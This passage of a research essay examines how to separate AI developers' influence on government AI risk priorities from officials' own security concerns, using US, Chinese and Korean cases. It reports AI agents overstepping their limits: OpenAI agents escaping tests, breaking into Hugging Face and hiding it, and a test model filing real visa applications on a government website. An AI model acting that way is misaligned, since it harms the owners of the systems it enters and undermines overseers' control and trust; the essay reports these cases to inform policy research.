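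Even a perfect correlation between ties to US developers and risk rankings would not identify the cause. The governments closest to US developers are mostly US allies that share intelligence with Washington, so they would probably name similar threats even without industry influence. Accounting for alliances, wealth, domestic developers and the date of each document, as well as ties to US developers, would mean testing five explanations with only eight cases. Coding individual agencies or US states would give a larger sample, but these bodies have less say over national priorities.

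### Following one country over time

Comparing a country with its own earlier documents removes many of these problems, because its political system, alliances and legal traditions usually change slowly. The researcher can then check whether the country's priorities changed when its exposure to US developers changed.

China's frameworks allow a version of this test. Direct ties to US developers stayed close to zero from 2024 to 2026, but loss of control went from the last item on a list of 26 to a governing principle and then to a theme of the preface. Growing contact with US companies can't explain that change. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, offers another explanation in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), saying that AI moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks from late 2025, so risks that began online could now reach the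 physical world.

Events at US companies probably contributed. Two weeks before the third framework came out, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for vigilance over models that escape their test environments and attack real systems, according to The Standard. OpenAI's agents had done that in July, when they broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's failure may have influenced Chinese officials more than any submission could have, though as a shared event rather than as lobbying.

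South Korea allows a test in the other direction, because its ties to US developers have grown. Its parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and OpenAI opened an office in Seoul the following year. OhmyNews reports that the science ministry is revising its guidelines on high-impact AI, with a target of January 2027. If the revision adds misuse, which the law left out, a researcher could look for OpenAI's wording in the new text and for meetings between the company and officials between the law's passage and the revision. South Korea's testing institute has also been working with Singapore on principles for AI agents, so a new section on agents would have an obvious source other than a US company.

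The US changed its priorities quickly after a new president took office in January 2025, while developers' access to Washington remained high. Such a large change with so little change in access suggests that politics was the cause. However, it is hard to separate these influences by studying one country, because an election can replace officials, their advisers and the companies they listen to at the same time.

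## How can developer influence be told apart from officials' own security concerns?

A government document may rank misuse as the top AI risk because developers persuaded officials or because officials had security concerns of their own, and the document alone can't show which. The two causes also mix, because security officials and developers attend the same briefings and recruit from each other. To separate them, a researcher has to find situations where they would lead to different results. The table lists five from the US, with a column for the other possible explanations, which are events that everyone saw and advice from think tanks and funders.

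| Situation | If developers set the priorities | If officials already held them | If outside advisers or events did | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early documents | Misuse comes first only after close contact | Misuse comes first years earlier | Misuse rises after a particular paper or attack | Intelligence and defence bodies put hostile uses first in 2016 and 2021; a leading biodefence panel made AI a priority only in 2026 |
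| Conflicting interests | Companies get their way | Security officials get their way | The result follows outside advice or new evidence | Chip controls began against Nvidia's interests and later loosened; the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limits |
| New officials, same companies | Little changes | A lot changes | Little changes unless the advisers or evidence do | Social harms fell and competition rose, while misuse and voluntary agreements stayed |
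| New message, same officials | Officials follow the new message | Officials ignore it | Officials react to events, whatever companies say | Loss of control rose, but officials refused to slow development |
| Agencies with different contact | More contact goes with more stress on misuse | Each agency's job decides | Each agency's advisers decide | The Justice Department kept to misuse while a White House task force added control of models |

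### What officials wrote before developers briefed them

James Clapper's threat assessment of February 2016 included a passage on AI. It listed vulnerability to cyberattacks, difficulty identifying attackers, help for foreign weapons and spying, accidents, and unemployment. OpenAI was two months old and Anthropic didn't exist until 2021, so intelligence officials had put hackers and hostile states ahead of faulty systems before either company was likely to have briefed them. Because the passage is only a few lines long, it is better evidence of how officials ranked the dangers than of how much they worried about them.

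The National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) gave a much fuller view in its March 2021 report. In the *Chair and Vice Chair Letter*, Eric Schmidt and Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, wrote that "States, criminals, and terrorists will conduct AI-powered cyber attacks" and would fit AI software to commercial drones. The contents page of NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) gives the same order of concerns, with emerging threats in Chapter 1 and whether people can be confident in AI systems in Chapter 7.

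Some of the commission's members came from technology companies, so its report isn't a clean record of what officials thought. VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* lists the head of Google's cloud AI business among them. Google already owned DeepMind, and Microsoft had invested in OpenAI in 2019. But officials who wanted to hear about AI had chosen these members. According to NSCAI's list of members, Defense Secretary James Mattis nominated the Google executive, and senior members of congressional committees nominated the other company members.

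If the executives influenced the report, they are more likely to have influenced its remedies than its list of threats, which resembles Clapper's. Schmidt and Work concluded that the US could not defend itself against AI-enabled threats without using AI throughout its own forces and agencies. Several of the commissioners' companies sold cloud computing or AI services that the government would need to do this. Andy Jassy, then head of Amazon's cloud business, spoke of "meaningful urgency" at the meeting that approved the report.

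OpenAI researchers had also written about misuse before the commission began work. In February 2018, they and researchers from Oxford, Cambridge and other organisations published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which sorted the dangers into digital, physical and political security. Schmidt and Work's letter mentions cyberattacks, armed drones and disinformation, which is one example of each. These are obvious examples, so the match is weak evidence of borrowing. The commission's working papers might show whether its staff used the 2018 report. If they did, OpenAI had a small part in the misuse framing, because most of the report's authors worked elsewhere.

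Biosecurity specialists took longer to focus on AI. NSCAI warned in 2021 that AI could help to engineer pathogens. That year, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an expert panel now based at the Atlantic Council think tank, published a programme with 15 technology priorities that didn't include AI. The commission added AI as the sixteenth only in July 2026, in *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026). The list names technologies to invest in, so AI's absence in 2021 doesn't prove that the members saw no danger in it.

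Early documents therefore provide stronger evidence of officials' own concerns about cyberattacks and weapons than about AI-assisted biology, but they can't show why attention to a risk grew. For example, an official who wrote one paragraph about AI misuse in 2016 may have requested funding to address it in 2023 because of a developer's briefing. A researcher should chart how much officials wrote and spent on each risk each year, and look for developers' influence in the years when either amount jumped.

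### When companies and officials wanted different things

#### Chip exports

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, almost eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Nvidia, the main seller, had just told investors that new licensing requirements could cost it $400 million in one quarter. Officials put their fear of China's military ahead of a large company's sales, which is good evidence that the fear was their own.

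By 2025 AI developers disagreed about chip export controls. Dinesh found that Google, OpenAI and Meta asked for looser controls in the Action Plan consultation. Anthropic asked for tighter ones. In May 2025 the Trump administration withdrew President Biden's last export rule, issued that January, which sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips. Two months later the Plan promised stricter enforcement of the remaining controls. Each developer could therefore claim partial success.

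Nvidia's case is the best evidence that a company could overcome security objections. In April 2025 officials stopped sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. They reversed the decision in July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied President Trump. In December Trump agreed to sales of the more powerful H200 in return for a share of the revenue for the government. The H20 was no less useful to China's military in July than in April. But the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the reversal to trade talks with China, so the president may have been using the chips as leverage in those talks.

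Export controls belong under foreign competition in the codebook. They can show whether companies are able to win a direct conflict with security officials, but not whether companies changed how officials rank misuse and loss of control.

#### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 is more closely related to AI risk. The Pentagon wanted to use AI models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted that its Claude models not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons.

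On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally uses for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day and said it contained similar limits. Anthropic sued the government in March.

Anthropic raised dangers that rarely appear in official lists, such as mass surveillance and unreliable weapons. Mass surveillance would be misuse by the government itself, whereas security documents nearly always describe misuse by adversaries. An unreliable weapon would be classed as an accident risk. Anthropic had warned officials about a weakness in its own product, and they punished it for setting limits. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers can set a security agency's priorities.

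Critics could reply that the Pentagon already had firm views about who decides how it uses weapons, and that companies have more influence where officials have no settled opinion. In 2023, few officials had a settled opinion on whether a model might deceive its developer. The Pentagon could also turn to OpenAI, so Anthropic had far less leverage than all the developers would have had together.

### New officials, same companies

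The change of president in January 2025 replaced the political leadership while the main AI companies stayed the same. Biden's executive order had listed AI being "safe and secure" as its first principle and innovation and competition as its second, as quoted in the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). Trump revoked the order on his first day and made AI dominance the goal three days later.

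The AI Safety Institute's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave it access to major new models before and after their release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute continued this work after it became CAISI. Because developers kept their access to the government's testers, the new officials' politics explain better than developer influence why bias and misinformation became lower priorities and competition with China became a higher one.

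The fear of misuse persisted after the change. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes the Action Plan's warning that AI could open "new pathways for malicious actors" to make pathogens. It also cites a similar 2025 warning from a separate national security commission about adversaries misusing biotechnology.

This continuity has three possible explanations. Developers may have kept pressing the point, career staff in the security agencies may have stayed and written similar passages, or the new officials may have found the evidence convincing. A researcher could find offices that lost their biosecurity experts in 2025 and check whether biosecurity also disappeared from those offices' documents. If it did, the experts had probably been the main source of that concern there.

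The Biden and Trump administrations disagreed about most of AI policy, but both relied on voluntary agreements with developers. Biden obtained safety promises from AI companies in 2023, and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies in September 2026. These agreements are a better sign of company influence than anything in either administration's list of dangers, because voluntary promises suit companies whichever party is in power. Presidents' limited power to regulate without Congress could also explain the agreements, but Biden had used a defence production law to require reports from developers, so voluntary promises weren't the only option.

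The companies adjusted their message, and several stressed American leadership in their 2025 comments, but the president had already set the goal of dominance.

### Same officials, new message

In 2026, developers changed their message while Trump and his senior advisers stayed in office. Nearly 700 OpenAI agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*.

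In September Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a public warning, and a few days later Amodei called for a global slowdown of AI development. Common Dreams' *The Gordian Knot of AI Alignment* summarises the three dangers named in Amodei's essay as losing control of AI systems, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed the call to pace development.

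If developers set official priorities, we would expect the administration to have moved loss of control up its list and considered slowing development. Trump first responded by telling a technology conference that the fear of AI taking over was "a hoax". Two weeks later he signed the Accord, and on 4 October he created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The table lists what officials did before and after the companies changed their message, with a rough code for the danger the officials had in mind.

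| Date in 2026 | Official action | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| June | Trump orders voluntary government checks of advanced models before release | Mainly cyberattacks |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the Accord with Trump | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; models that hack systems |
| Early October | The task force tells developers to disclose incidents immediately | Loss of control |
| 13 October | The Justice Department sets up its own AI task force | Misuse |
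| 15 October | The White House task force chooses three subjects for a report on risk | Cybersecurity; biosecurity; "model control and accountability" |
| 16 October | NIST and two cybersecurity agencies publish voluntary practices for incidents during training | Unclear without coding the text |
| November | The White House task force discusses how banks, energy firms and emergency services could report AI-powered attacks | Misuse and loss of control |

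Loss of control clearly rose as a government priority. The 2025 Action Plan mentioned it briefly as a research topic. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that by October 2026 it was one of three subjects in the report that the task force commissioned from the president's science advisers. Misuse still accounts for most of the other two subjects. *AI #196*, a late-November newsletter by thezvi, also notes a new national policy on screening orders for genetic material.

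#### Did the warnings or the break-ins move them?

Timing suggests that incidents affected officials more than executives' arguments did. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted visa applications on a live government website. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form failed to load, so the model found the real one. It filed 20 incomplete applications between May and August. The task force demanded immediate disclosure of such incidents, and Clayton used the case to explain why the task force was considering compulsory reporting. The same administration had dismissed Amodei's general warning a few weeks earlier.

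Officials also adopted only the part of the message that the incidents illustrated. They asked companies to report and contain rogue systems but did not agree to slower development. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, argues that slowing down would not stop adversaries from advancing. This is a security argument, but Kupor came to government from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had its own reasons to oppose a slowdown.

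Developers still affected which incidents officials heard about. Anthropic reported the visa applications itself, and IBTimes UK notes that AI companies often disclosed agent breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. If a company reports one kind of incident promptly and another kind late or never, its choices influence officials even when those officials respond only to events. To measure this, a researcher would need incident records from sources outside the companies, such as reports by the organisations whose systems the agents entered.

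Pressure from voters is another possible cause. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* describes AI as a volatile issue in that November's congressional elections, with widespread alarm about job losses and loss of control. An administration under that pressure might have created a task force even if developers had said nothing and the president still thought the fears were exaggerated.

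#### A new danger with the same kind of remedy

The Accord and its aftermath directly test the critics' assumption that developers face more duties once officials fear the systems themselves.

The signatories promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee both, according to a law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The controls are meant partly to stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems, which counts as loss of control. Clayton also put responsibility on developers, saying of AI systems that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible" (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026).

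But the promises are voluntary, and many developers already had internal safety teams. The Accord leaves open only the possibility of turning its steps into law "over time". The task force did not discuss any new rules at its first meeting, and the administration had announced no compulsory reporting by the task force's November meeting. The companies have since promised to set up their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and to convene the board committees by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

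Officials had named a danger in the developers' own systems, but developers still faced no new binding federal duties. This weakens the critics' account of what a misuse framing does for companies. Under this administration, the president's opposition to regulation protected developers, and which danger officials named made little difference. Amodei has since written a second essay on what AI legislation should include, according to thezvi's *AI #197*. If Congress or the White House keeps refusing such legislation, officials will again have resisted a developer that asks for rules.

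The official response also addressed a less severe danger than the executives' warnings did. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, warned in November that people could lose control of systems that improve themselves. Officials discussed breaches, reporting and liability. Both belong under loss of control, but incomplete visa forms are far less severe than a permanent loss of human authority. Coders should record severity separately, or they will conclude that officials adopted a warning when they adopted only its mildest form.

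Researchers can run a cleaner test on the science advisers' report, because they can write down their predictions before it appears, probably in February 2027. If incidents influenced officials, the report's section on control should draw on the break-ins and concentrate on containing and reporting rogue agents. If the executives influenced them, it should discuss pacing and systems that improve themselves. If officials have only added a heading to satisfy the public, the section should be short and deal mainly with liability. The investor David Sacks leads the council that will write the report, so a report that favours industry might reflect investors' views more than developers'.

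### Agencies with more and less contact

If developers led officials to prioritise misuse, the agencies that have the most contact with developers should emphasise it most. The Justice Department doesn't test models with developers as CAISI does, but its October memo dealt with misuse throughout. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the memo's targets were foreign states, international criminal organisations, and people or companies that commit fraud or other crimes. Two days later, the White House task force, which was dealing directly with developers over their incidents, made control of models one of its three subjects.

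This is the opposite of what the critics' claim predicts, but the agencies' jobs easily explain it. Prosecutors charge people, so they look for people who misuse AI. NIST has close contact with developers and wrote guidance limited to misuse, which fits the critics' claim better, though the agency was also carrying out a president's order.

Contact with one company can also expose an agency to several framings, since the agency might meet both the company's lobbyists and its most worried researchers. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, CAISI's former head of safety, now thinks building AI as fast as possible would make the chance of an AI takeover roughly 50%. A count of meetings with "OpenAI" or "Anthropic" would treat a conversation with someone like him the same as one with a lobbyist.

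Officials also change what they emphasize. On 16 October, Clayton talked to CNBC about espionage, competition from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the misuse of open models, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. The next day he focused on developers' responsibility for what their systems do. One interview would have misrepresented his priorities, so researchers need several statements from each official and should prefer documents that commit staff or money.

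A researcher would separate the effect of contact with developers from the effect of officials' jobs by comparing offices that do similar work but deal with developers to different degrees. Two of the Energy Department's weapons laboratories would make a good pair if one had tested developers' models and the other hadn't. Their documents from before the testing would have to show similar concern about AI, because a laboratory that was already worried would be more likely to volunteer for the tests.

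#### Giving officials the same warning from different messengers

Officials choose whom they listen to, so their contact with developers is hard to interpret as evidence of influence. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes (2019) found that senior congressional staff who relied more on business and conservative groups had a more distorted picture of what constituents wanted. The groups may have misled the staff, or staff who already held those views may have preferred those groups.

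A survey experiment removes this problem by randomly assigning the source of a warning. Some officials read the same short warning about AI-assisted biological attacks, attributed to a developer, an intelligence agency or a university. The other officials read no warning. All of them then divide 100 points among the dangers in the codebook. The researcher can avoid deceiving anyone if all three organisations have made the claim and agree to be named.

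- If officials who read the warning give biological misuse more points than those who read nothing, the message itself persuades people.
- If they give it more points when the developer's name is attached, they defer to developers.
- If all the groups give it the same number, the officials had probably made up their minds, or had heard the warning too often for one more memo to matter.

A second version with a warning about loss of control would show whether officials find developers more credible on one danger than on the other. Officials may trust a company that reports a fault in its own product, since it seems to gain little by admitting it, but they may also suspect it of advertising the product's power.

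The main difficulty is finding enough officials. Suppose 50% of officials put biological misuse first after reading the university's warning, and the researcher wants to detect a 10-point difference for the developer's. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real effect, each group needs:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.10² ≈ 392

Four groups would need almost 1,600 officials, far more than work on AI risk in most governments. With 50 in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 28 points or more. The researcher could recruit from security agencies more broadly, but those officials would know less about AI and might be easier to persuade.

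Even a large experiment would measure only the short-term effect of one memo. Developers deal with officials for years, and may influence them most by deciding which subjects reach a memo at all. Officials who know that researchers are studying industry influence may also avoid seeming impressed by a company.

### When both explanations are partly right

Some official priorities combine an old worry with new evidence from a company, and biodefence is the clearest example. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense reports that in controlled trials, people with modest scientific training made much stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had an advanced AI model. It also notes that screening orders for synthetic DNA has been a defence for more than two decades. The commission's worry about biological weapons long predates chatbots, but its evidence about AI comes from tests of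 developers' products. Anthropic has run trials of this kind on its own models, so a researcher should check whose trials the commission relied on.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, relied more openly on a company's evidence. Its report on a planning exercise (NTI, 2025) cites Anthropic's finding that its latest model could help someone with a basic technical background to develop a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. NTI was already concerned about such weapons, but Anthropic supplied the evidence that chatbots could add to the threat.

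When developer influence and officials' own security concerns both shape a priority, researchers can't always determine how much each contributed. Suppose, for example, that the share of a hypothetical biosecurity office's budget that goes to AI depends on both.

| | No evidence from a company | Evidence from a company |
|---|---|---|
| **No earlier worry about biological attacks** | 2% | 5% |
| **Earlier worry about biological attacks** | 10% | 30% |

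In a hypothetical case, an office already worried about a risk receives evidence from a company and spends 30% of its budget on that risk. Without the company it would have spent 10%, so the company's influence is 20 points. Without the earlier worry it would have spent 5%, so the worry's influence is 25 points. These add up to 45 points, but the office would have spent 2% with neither, so the total increase is only 28 points. The sum is too high because the worry and the evidence each strengthened the other's effect, and adding the two influences counts that joint effect twice. A researcher should therefore report what would have happened without the company and avoid claims such as "industry was 40% responsible".

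A researcher could follow one company finding, such as Anthropic's on biological attacks, through the documents of security, health and transport agencies and compare how much each changed. If the finding influenced only agencies that already feared biological attacks, it strengthened an existing priority. If it influenced agencies with no such history, it created a new one.

Officials' worries also shape what companies say. A developer that wants a meeting with a security agency will naturally raise cyberattacks first, and the agency will then hear its own concerns repeated by an expert. Such warnings may make officials more confident in their concerns without telling them anything new. To detect this, a researcher can check what a developer wrote about a danger before an agency asked for comments on it, and whether the developer's internal research on the subject grew along with its public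 statements.

In 2026 the government influenced even what companies call the technology. On 29 September Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its documents. The companies signed an Accord that used the new term, and Musk backed renaming SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI. Researchers who compare texts from before and after that date will have to search for both terms. They also need to warn their coders, because AI safety researchers have long used "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability. A coder or language model unaware of the order could mistake a routine procurement notice for a warning about loss of control.
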